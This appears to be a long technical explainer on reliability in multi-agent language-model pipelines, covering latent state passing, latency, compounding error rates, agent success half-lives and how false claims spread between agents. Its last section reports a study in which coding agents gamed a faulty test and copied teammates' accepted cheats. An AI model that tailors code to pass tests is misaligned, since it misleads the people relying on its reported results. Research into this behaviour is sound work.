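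### Passing internal state instead of text

LatentMAS, the method of Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removes the writing as well. Normally a model's last layer produces a vector (a list of numbers), the model uses it to choose a token, and that token becomes the next input. LatentMAS skips the choice of token. It multiplies the vector h by a fixed matrix, so that it resembles an ordinary input, and feeds it straight back:

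e = hWₐ,  Wₐ ≈ W_out⁺ W_in.

Here W_in converts tokens into input vectors, W_out converts final vectors into scores for possible tokens, and ⁺ marks an approximate inverse. The agent repeats this step up to 80 times. The system then places the agent's whole KV cache, including its original input, in front of the next agent's, and only the last agent writes text.

Across nine tests with open models, the method used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than teams that exchange text and ran about four times as fast. On easy science questions with Qwen3-8B, it used 490 output tokens, compared with 2,085 for the text-based team and 656 for a single agent. Its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the text-based team and 95.6% for the single agent.

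This design makes the pipeline harder for people to inspect. A text-based chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver leaves three intermediate messages that a developer can read, while LatentMAS leaves only the solver's answer. If the hospital's record agent passed on its state this way and the confirmation named the wrong knee, the trace would contain no summary to show where the mistake arose. The state would also carry the patient's whole record to the next agent.

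Translating the state into text for a log would bring back much of the cost. Zou and colleagues estimate on theoretical grounds that one step in Qwen3-8B can hold as much information as 377 tokens of text. At that rate, a complete transcript of 40 steps could need about 15,000 tokens. KVCOMM avoids this problem because its agents still write readable messages. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which developers generally don't have when they use a commercial model through its public interface.

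### Four changes to a financial pipeline

In *Optimizing latency in multi-agent systems*, a bachelor thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Prum (2026) made four successive changes to a pipeline that writes reports on the US stock market. One agent fetches data, one calculates indicators, one draws a chart and one writes the report. Prum ran each version eight times.

The first change was to run the calculation and chart agents in parallel. Median delay fell only from 98.5 to 98.0 seconds for a report on January 2018 and from 93.3 to 91.7 seconds for one on March 2020. Prum suggests that the agents competed for the same model endpoint, the address through which the cloud provider serves the model. Delays varied less when the chart agent used a different provider. But the chart took only 6.2 seconds to make, so running the agents in parallel could have saved at most that much. In the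 January test, the calculation agent also became 5.4 seconds slower, which cancelled most of the possible saving.

Having the calculation agent write one Python script for all the indicators helped much more. Before, it had called a calculator separately for each step and reread its history every time. With the script, the January report's delay fell to 71.2 seconds and its cost fell by 55%. The quality score rose from 3.75 to 5 out of 5, mainly because the numbers were now right. The scores came from a language model that had the correct values for comparison, but no person checked them.

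The chart agent's input included descriptions of 26 drawing tools. Removing the irrelevant ones cut that input from about 42,000 tokens to 10,000 and reduced the pipeline's remaining cost by 30%. This change saved almost no time because the chart agent already finished before the calculation agent.

Finally, Prum gave the data and chart agents a much cheaper model. This cut the cost of a January report to $0.06, 77% below the original, but the delay rose by 2.7%. The cheaper model wrote more text when fetching data, and the calculation agent had to read it. On a request covering two months, the cheaper model reached its output limit and the pipeline failed. The original pipeline had also failed on this request, because the calculation agent sent malformed input to its calculator. Only the versions that used the Python script and the stronger model for every agent completed it.

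### Folding subagents into one agent

A developer can avoid handoffs by turning each subagent's instructions into a file for a single agent. The agent starts with a short description of each file in its context and opens a file only when it reaches the part of the job that file covers. Anthropic's tool search applies the same idea to tool descriptions.

Suppose each of the four booking systems needs its own 3,000-token instruction file. A single agent that has all four files from the start reads them in each of its 20 calls, which adds 240,000 input tokens. If it opens one file every five calls, the files add 150,000. Four efficient subagents would add only 60,000, because each reads only its own file. With caching, the single agent still costs slightly less overall, at $0.61 for input against $0.66 for the efficient team, because it repeats cheap cached text while the team has more new text.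 A team whose subagents make 15 calls each would cost $1.51.

In exchange, the hospital gives up separate contexts, restricted tools, parallel work and independent checks. Folding therefore suits sequential jobs whose steps mostly need the same information. A reviewer that needs a fresh context, or an agent that must not have access to the record, has to stay separate.

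## How error rates combine along a chain of stages

If each of n stages is right with probability p, and the result is right only when every stage is, the chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. A chain of ten stages that are each 95% accurate succeeds about 60% of the time, and a chain of a hundred stages at 99% succeeds about 37% of the time. At 95% per stage, the hospital assistant's four agents would get 81% of bookings right.

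By the same formula, the longest chain that still succeeds with probability s has ln(s)/ln(p) stages. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to show how much small gains in accuracy matter. A chain's chance of success falls to one half after about 69 stages at 99% accuracy per stage, and after about 693 stages at 99.9%.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that errors at different stages are independent, that any error makes the final result wrong, and that no later stage corrects an earlier error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the formula under exactly these conditions, which real pipelines rarely meet.

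Errors tend to cluster in hard tasks, so errors at different stages aren't independent. Suppose half of the hospital's requests are easy, with 99% accuracy per stage, and half are hard, with 91%. The average is still 95%, but all ten stages succeed 65% of the time instead of 60%. Clustering makes pⁿ too pessimistic even when no errors are repaired. Many errors are also harmless. A misspelt street name in the patient's summary doesn't change which slot the booking agent reserves.

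### When later stages repair mistakes

Let x(t) be the probability that the result is right after t stages. A stage that receives a right input makes a new error with probability a. A stage that receives a wrong input produces a right output with probability r, the repair rate. Then

x(t+1) = (1 − a)x(t) + r(1 − x(t)).

The first term represents right results that stay right, and the second represents wrong results that the next stage repairs. When r = 0, the formula reduces to pⁿ, with p = 1 − a. When r > 0, accuracy stops falling at r/(a + r), where repairs balance new errors.

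If each stage turns a correct input wrong with probability a = 0.05 and repairs a wrong one with probability r = 0.20, a chain that starts from a correct input is correct 81% of the time after ten stages, compared with 60% without repair. Its accuracy never falls below 80%. The accuracy of a long chain depends only on the ratio of r to a, so either halving a or doubling r raises it to 89%. In a short chain, preventing errors helps more than repairing them. After four stages, halving a gives 93% and doubling r gives 90%.

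If r = 1 − a, a stage is equally accurate whatever input it gets, so accuracy stays at 1 − a however long the chain is. An agent that ignores the previous answer and solves the whole task again would behave this way.

### Errors that no later stage can undo

The model gives every mistake the same chance of repair at every stage. But the repair rate is zero for a wrong knee in the record agent's summary, which no later agent can check. An average repair rate can hide such cases. Suppose r is 0.40 for half of all new errors and zero for the other half:

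| Stages | No repair | r = 0.20 for every error | r = 0.40 for half, zero for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 80% | 9% |

Over four stages the two repair models give the same accuracy. Over a hundred, the errors beyond repair accumulate and accuracy heads towards zero.

An irreversible action has a similar effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third state to the model, in which the run has failed for good. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a run with an error recovers with probability r or fails irreversibly with probability 0.05. Raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. But repair only delays this failure. With r at 0.25, the chance of avoiding it keeps falling, to about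 1% after 1,000 steps, whereas the two-state model with the same error and repair rates would settle at 89% accuracy.

An attempted repair can also do damage. If the booking agent reserves a slot but the confirmation gets lost, retrying may book a second one. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

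### How often agents repair their own mistakes

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined how often single agents repaired their own errors in 1,259 recorded runs on desktop programs and websites. Two language models labeled the errors, and three researchers checked the labels. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help. They repaired 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, though the web agent also used a different model and different software.

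On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.9%. Half of the repairs took no more than two steps, but the slowest took 78. These percentages include repairs made at any later point in the run, so they are not values of r, which applies to a single stage.

In the same data, an unrepaired error didn't always make the task fail. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none. The repair rate also varied. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of other errors. The agent may have reused a fix that worked, or the errors that recur may be easier to repair.

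Evidence from teams is much less encouraging. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate the traces. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but never fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Although 68 traces contained evidence against the error before the run failed, agents acted on it in only 7. The sample leaves out every run that a repair saved, so it can't be used to estimate how often teams repair errors. The annotations also have no human check beyond a comparison with existing labels.

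### The half-life argument

METR, a research organisation, measures how agents' success falls as tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the time a person needs for it, and an agent's 50% horizon (T₅₀) as the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of stages. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

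S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

Under the formula, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly, from about 50% at an hour and a half to just above 20% at twelve hours, where a constant failure rate predicts 6%.

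In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis used a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The value of k matters most where users need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the 99% horizon is 51 seconds if k = 1 and 3 seconds if k = 0.6. METR's curve, which fits the data about as well, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve. Ord concludes that the 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

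Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that such curves can't show how the failure rate changes within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose success halves every 10 minutes on hard tasks and every 100 minutes on easy ones, and the test has equal numbers of both. The pooled success rate is 72% at 10 minutes and 29% at 80 minutes. With a constant failure rate, success that started at 72% would be down to 7% by then. The pooled failure rate appears to decline, even though the rate within each task is constant, because the agent's successes on long tasks are nearly all on easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's can fit a constant, falling or rising failure rate within each task.

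Running each task several times helps to separate these cases. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a 10-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a 20-minute task. In the example, both probabilities are 56%. If the failure rate falls during the task, two short runs are riskier than one long run, because the early period, when failure is most likely, occurs twice.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For all five frontier models in the older data release, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising rate depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that the runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Even a clear result could mean that difficulty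 for agents grows faster than human completion time, with no change in the agent as it works. To settle this, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

The failure rate might rise because mistakes lead to further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a dictionary that mapped words to numbers. On each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models almost always got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

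To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as right if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history, so a long context alone was not the problem, but they too did worse when the history contained mistakes. One possible cause is that models learn to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, so earlier errors make further errors more likely.

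Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped the models that did not reason first, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on the deleted material. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, because the checks filled the context and introduced new mistakes.

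Reasoning models are less reliable when they have to read a wrong answer closely. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave these models hard problems with a wrong draft solution, usually from another model, and told them to verify the draft before solving the problem. The table averages the results on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy without a draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
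|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The right-hand column measures the repair rate almost directly, since it shows how often a stage with a wrong input produces a right output. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, this rate is nearly as high as their accuracy without a draft, so the wrong input did little harm. For GPT-OSS-20B, it is about a third of the model's accuracy without a draft. Labelling the draft as wrong didn't solve the problem for the open models. On a number puzzle, their new solutions still resembled the wrong draft in structure more than solutions written without a draft did. All these models date from 2025. The strongest ones were tested only on mathematics problems, so their losses may be larger on other work.

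Error and repair rates can also differ between parts of the same task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, number 400 records in a row as it processed them. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but when Serval changed one number in its history by 10, it kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It recovered only when given an exact reminder of the right count before each message, and then it returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

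Long contexts may lower the repair rate as well. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra context made reasoning models check their own work less often and less effectively.

### Other arguments against exponential decay

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that pⁿ understates reliability when n counts every token. Drawing on earlier measurements, they say that only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If each token has a 0.1% chance of error, a 1,000-token answer is free of errors 37% of the time. If only 100 of those tokens matter, the answer is right 90% of the time. The success rate can stop falling with length if the number of important tokens stops growing. For a pipeline, this suggests counting the decisions that affect the result instead of the model calls. But an average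 error rate could then be misleading, because the important decisions may also be the hard ones.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, question the idea that each step has a separate chance of failure. They propose that small inaccuracies inside the model build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, one for the level of noise and one for the number of plausible wrong tokens. It matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on many but not all repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic. The formula describes errors within a model's processing, so it is of little use for predicting what happens when one agent hands a finished result to another.

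Exponential decay also matters less if the error rate per step is low enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed more than a million steps by voting at each one. Without repair, a system can make at most about one error per 1.4 million steps if it is to have an even chance of completing a million steps.

### From one agent's steps to several agents

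Ord, Zhao, Sinha and colleagues, Serval, and Duan and colleagues all studied single agents working through many steps. Their results apply to a chain of agents only if a handoff affects errors in the same way as another step in a single agent's history. There are reasons to think a handoff could lead to either more or fewer errors than another step would.

A new agent doesn't see the previous agent's failed attempts, so a handoff may stop self-conditioning in the same way as trimming the history. But if the summary contains a wrong result, the new agent receives it without the work that might have revealed the mistake. Cheng and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a handoff, since most of the drafts came from other models, but every model in it had the full problem and could start again. The hospital's booking agent can't start again from a record it has never seen, so GPT-5's high repair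 rate would apply only to agents with access to the original information.

The agents' errors must also be about as independent as the formula assumes. When agents in a chain run on the same model, their shared misconceptions make it more likely that all of them are right together, but less likely that a later agent will notice an earlier one's mistake. Measurements of how errors pass between agents are therefore a better guide than calculations from single-agent data.

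Whether splitting a task helps depends partly on how the failure rate changes during the task. A forum post, *on economics of a s i agents*, argues that dividing a long plan among agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because the failure rate falls during a task and each new agent restarts at the high initial rate. Suppose one agent completes a task half the time, and the task is split into four equal parts for four fresh agents. If the Weibull curve describes failures within the task, all four parts succeed with probability 2^(−4^(1−k)), which is 30% for k = 0.6, 50% for k = 1 and 84% for k = 2.

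The forum post's argument therefore holds only if k is below 1 within a task, and Zhao found no evidence of that. Zhao's median estimate for frontier models in the newer data is close to k = 2, at which splitting the task would help. But these percentages assume perfect handoffs. If k = 1, any loss at a handoff makes the team worse than the single agent, while at k = 2 the team still does better as long as each of its three handoffs has less than about a 16% chance of ruining the result.

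## How a false statement passes from one agent to the next

How far a false statement spreads depends on whether the agents that receive it adopt, revise or reject it. If several agents adopt it, a later agent will find it in several messages and may take the repetition as confirmation.

### From one mistake to a shared belief

Suppose the patient's follow-up is due within six weeks, but the hospital's record agent writes "six months".

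1. The record agent puts the mistake in its summary.
2. The handoff gives the summary to the insurance and booking agents but leaves out the page of the record that would expose the mistake.
3. The insurance agent may adopt the mistake and check cover for a visit in six months. It may revise it to "a follow-up later this year", which is vaguer but still misleading. Or it may see that the insurer expects the visit within six weeks, and reject the summary's version.
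4. If the insurance agent adopts the mistake, the booking agent reads "six months" in two messages. They look like two sources, although both go back to one summary.

An agent can adopt a claim without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a false claim as adopted if an agent's output implies it, or if the agent's conclusion would fail without it. By this definition, a booking agent that reserves a slot five months away has adopted the mistake even if it never mentions the deadline. An agent that quotes the claim to reject it has not adopted it.

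Agreement between agents is good evidence only if they reached their answers independently. Suppose an agent that reads the record gets the deadline wrong 5% of the time. If three agents read it separately and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 1 of 8,000 cases. If one agent reads it and the other two copy its summary, all three will be wrong in 1 of 20 cases. A receiver that treats the copies as separate readings underestimates the risk by a factor of 400.

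The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, lists this kind of false consensus among the main ways teams of agents fail. It is not yet known how many false sources it takes to mislead an agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a scout lies to other agents. A commentary on that paper, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, guesses that accuracy would first rise with the number of sources, then collapse once enough false ones agreed.

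### A tracer error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues compared frameworks using teams of three or four agents. They put the same false statement, an outdated notice about a data source, in the standing instructions of each team's first agent, then tracked the share of agents that had adopted it after each message.

| Topology | Frameworks | How the error spread | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
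| Chain | MetaGPT, LangChain | One agent at a time | 100%, 89.2% |
| Orchestrator with subagents | LangGraph, CrewAI | In a jump, once the orchestrator adopted it | 100%, 100% |
| All-to-all | AutoGen, CAMEL | To nearly everyone within three messages | 100%, 100% |

The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, even in teams with a reviewer. A reviewer that reads only the team's own messages probably has nothing to check such a notice against.

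These figures overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because agents are supposed to trust their standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message instead, it rarely reached the final output. The main exception was MetaGPT on logic and calculation problems, where the claim reached the output in 46.7% of runs. Claims that an attacker had made to look credible reached the output far more often.

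An error that began with the orchestrator reached all agents in both LangGraph and CrewAI, but one that began with a subagent reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The spread was smaller because other subagents see a subagent's error only if the orchestrator passes it on.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. They report an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds before a correction at message 2, and 3.9 before a correction at message 6. But a later correction leaves more time for contaminated rounds to occur, so these numbers don't show that late corrections fail more often.

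### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula borrowed from models of contagion. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

Here β is the probability that a sender that has adopted the claim passes it to a given receiver in a round, and δ is the probability that an agent drops it again. The decay rate δ is similar to the repair rate in the model of a chain of stages. The product runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads, so the term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of them passes the claim on.

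The researchers fitted the formula to a test in which five agents could pick up a meaningless codeword from one another. The fitted β was 0.92 in a chain and 0.37 in an all-to-all team, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain and 98% in the all-to-all team. At β = 0.37, a receiver has a 37% chance of picking up the codeword from one sender but an 84% chance if all four other agents send it. An agent can repeat a codeword without believing a claim, so this test is better evidence about contact between agents than about their judgement.

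The formula also gives a condition for early growth, βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue (in absolute size) of the matrix of links between agents. The spectral radius is 2 for an orchestrator with four subagents, 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 0 for a chain. A chain therefore never meets the condition, but the codeword still spread through one because the condition describes errors that circulate and return, and an error in a chain only has to move forward once. Xie and colleagues treat the condition as a rough guide.

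### Filtering claims between agents

To stop false claims from spreading, Xie and colleagues put a filter between the agents. It leaves the topology unchanged and works as follows:

1. The filter splits each message into separate claims and compares them with those it has already confirmed.
2. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones.
3. It returns contradicted claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite.
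4. It either passes on uncertain claims with a warning label or verifies them against a knowledge base, with a language model as judge.
5. It records where each claim came from, so that a developer can trace the error later.

The table gives averages for three frameworks. The tests included false claims made to look credible.

| Defence | Final output free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
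|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, uncertain claims labelled | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, influential agents' uncertain claims verified | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, all uncertain claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Verifying every uncertain claim took 2.7 times as many tokens as labelling them, and kept the false claim out of only another 5% of runs. Two existing defences used fewer tokens than any of the filters and kept the claim out of 79% and 76% of runs. However, they mostly did so by disrupting the work, and only 11% and 16% of runs gave a usable result.

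The filter has to block false claims as well as detect them. With detection but no blocking, it used 34,991 tokens and kept the false claim out in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence. It also needs a reliable source to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built a knowledge base for their tests, but a hospital would have to let the filter read the patient's record, which would expose private data to one more component.

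### Predicting the spread from single agents

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPA, a method that measures how individual agents respond to errors and uses those responses to predict what happens to the whole team. This avoids the expense of testing every possible error in every possible place.

They ran each question twice with the same model and workflow, once normally and once with an added error. A language model then compared each agent's input and output across the two runs. It scored the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four types of error: false facts, hallucinations (invented or unsupported content), departures from the source, and irrelevance to the task. An agent that ignores the added error produces much the same output in both runs, so the scores for its output are close to zero.

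For each agent, REPA estimates two matrices from these paired runs:

x_in = A f,  x_out = M x_in.

The vector f lists all the differences that feed into the agent, both from the altered source, if the agent reads it, and from the outputs of earlier agents. The input-assembly map A estimates how these differences combine in the agent's input, x_in. The response map M estimates how much of the input difference reaches the output, x_out. Both are matrices because one type of error can lead to another. For example, a false fact in the input can lead an agent to invent an explanation for it.

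Yu and colleagues fit A and M separately, using a regression that allows no negative coefficients and penalises large ones. To predict the final output, REPA starts with the measured difference at the source and applies each agent's maps in the order the agents run. If an agent runs several times in a feedback loop, each run counts as a separate step.

Suppose the hospital tracks only false facts, so every map is a single number. An added error changes the record agent's output by 0.40.

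- The insurance agent's input takes up 0.9 of that change (A), and its output takes up half of the input change (M). Its output therefore changes by 0.40 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18.
- The booking agent reads both messages. Its A is 0.6 for the summary and 0.3 for the insurance result, so its input changes by 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.294.
- If the booking agent's M is 0.8, its output changes by about 0.24.

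The summary affects the booking agent both directly and through the insurance agent, and the model adds the two effects. In this example, the direct effect accounts for 82% of the change, so protecting the insurance agent alone would not help much.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on new questions with three Qwen models and six workflows: a chain, parallel voting, debate, an orchestrator, a feedback loop and an all-to-all mesh. REPA's predictions of which conditions would respond most strongly had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measurements, where 1 would mean the same order, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the source to the final output. But REPA was hardly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the response, with an average error of about 0.23 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

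REPA's advantage in ranking may come partly from extra information. Its formula depends on which agents received the error, whereas the direct regression used one formula for a given model and workflow, whether the error went to a single agent or to all of them. A direct regression fitted separately for each case would be a stricter comparison.

The measurements also have weaknesses. The model that scored the differences could see information about the added error, though it was told not to treat this as evidence. Yu and colleagues later checked a scoring model against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they used a different scoring procedure, so the check doesn't validate the original scores.

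The score measures how strongly a team's output responds to an added error. It doesn't measure how often such errors arise or whether the final answer becomes wrong, so a high score also doesn't mean that a team is likely to fail. A wording change could raise the score without affecting the answer.

### What the errors did to accuracy

Yu and colleagues measured correctness separately, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When they added a false fact to the input all agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across the six workflows, depending on the model. When only one agent received the false fact and the others could still work from the correct version, accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 points.

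With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a false fact in the shared input lowered the all-to-all team's accuracy from 38% to 8%, while the feedback workflow's accuracy fell only from 34% to 28%. The largest of the three models was the most accurate on clean inputs in every workflow, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the false fact was present.

The researchers also used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved evidence. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens. Giving the evidence to one agent used only 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving it to every agent. It was also 4 points more accurate with the largest model, but less accurate with the two smaller ones.

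However, the evidence test used clean questions with no added errors, so it didn't test whether evidence stops a false statement from spreading. The 19 points show only that relevant documents help a team answer questions, and that one well-chosen agent may be enough to use them.

In a repair test, Yu and colleagues disabled some agents and let REPA choose one to restore to its original instructions. Accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact team's 32%. This is closer to fixing a fault, but a disabled agent leaves a gap in the work, which may be easier to find than a plausible false claim.

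### When later agents lower the error

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that agents made on their own. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. They split the answers into claims and scored each answer's hallucinations from 0 to 1. The score combined a check against reference facts and a language model's judgement.

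The amplification factor is the last agent's error score divided by the first agent's. A value above 1 would mean that the error grew. The factor was 0.84 for two agents and 0.64 for three, so later agents had lower error scores. But factual accuracy also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

Jamshidi and colleagues explain this by following claims from one agent to the next:

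| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Error preserved | 21.3% |
| Error weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Error amplified | 7.3% |
| True claim damaged or removed by overcorrection | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 1.6% |

An agent can lower the hallucination score by correcting a false claim or by writing less. Deleting true details lowers the risk of a false claim but makes the answer less complete.

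The main experiment can't separate the effect of the chain from differences between the models, because GPT-5.3 appears to have been first in every chain, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama's average score matches the average for third agents to six decimal places, as GPT-5.3's does for first agents. The score may therefore be lower at the end of the chain partly because Llama hallucinated less to begin with.

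A second experiment varied the order of the three models. GPT-5.3's error score was 0.42 in first place in the main experiment and 0.33 or 0.34 in last place in this one, depending on the order of the other two models. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to have lowered its error score by about 20%, less than the 36% reduction in the main three-agent chains. Its factual accuracy was about 79% in both first and last place, so the loss of accuracy in the main experiment may also have come from the change of model.

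### Why the studies disagree

Xie and colleagues found that an error usually reached the whole team, while Jamshidi and colleagues found that later agents reduced errors. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Suppose the first agent's answer contains ten false claims and the last agent's contains five. The average error has halved, but one of the remaining five claims may still have reached every agent.

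| Study | Starting error | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | One false notice in the first agent's instructions | Share of agents that adopted it | 89% to 100% |
| Yu and colleagues | A false fact in one agent's input or in the shared input | Accuracy of the final answer | Down 2–4 or 16–27 points on average |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The first agent's own mistakes | Last agent's hallucination score divided by the first's | 0.84 or 0.64 |

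Kim and colleagues use the term "error amplification" for something else again, a comparison of a team's errors with those of a single agent.

The agents also had different chances of detecting the error. A model may know enough about photosynthesis to correct a false claim from memory, but it can't know from memory whether a company has moved its data. The hospital's follow-up deadline is more like the location of the company's data, so Jamshidi and colleagues' correction rates would be a poor estimate of how often that pipeline would correct a false deadline.

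*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that one faulty agent reduces performance much more in some topologies than in others. Across six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones (where agents talk to each other as equals) and 23.7% in chains. The paper's conclusion gives larger falls for hierarchical systems, of 9.2% and 12.1% for two ways of adding errors, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

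Hierarchies did best in Huang and colleagues' tests, while in Xie and colleagues' tests an orchestrator's error reached every agent. The results differ because the faulty agents had different roles. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the faulty agent proposed solutions, and a judge or critic came after it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a higher-level agent can recover because it sees several versions of the answer. In their chains, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code. When they instead made the agent that assigns the work faulty, performance fell further than with a faulty worker in both systems they tested.

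Some of the added errors improved the results. An obvious bug could prompt another agent to ask for a rewrite, and the rewrite sometimes fixed an older bug too. Less obvious errors did more harm. In coding tasks, errors that let a program run but made it do the wrong thing hurt performance more than syntax errors did. Telling agents to challenge one another and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

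### When agents copy conduct

Agents can also pick up behaviors from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

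Few agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. An automated check labelled code in this record "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat wrote their own code, copying the approach but not the text.

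The label itself affected whether agents cheated. Among single agents that had seen no cheat but were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer replaced the automated check, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

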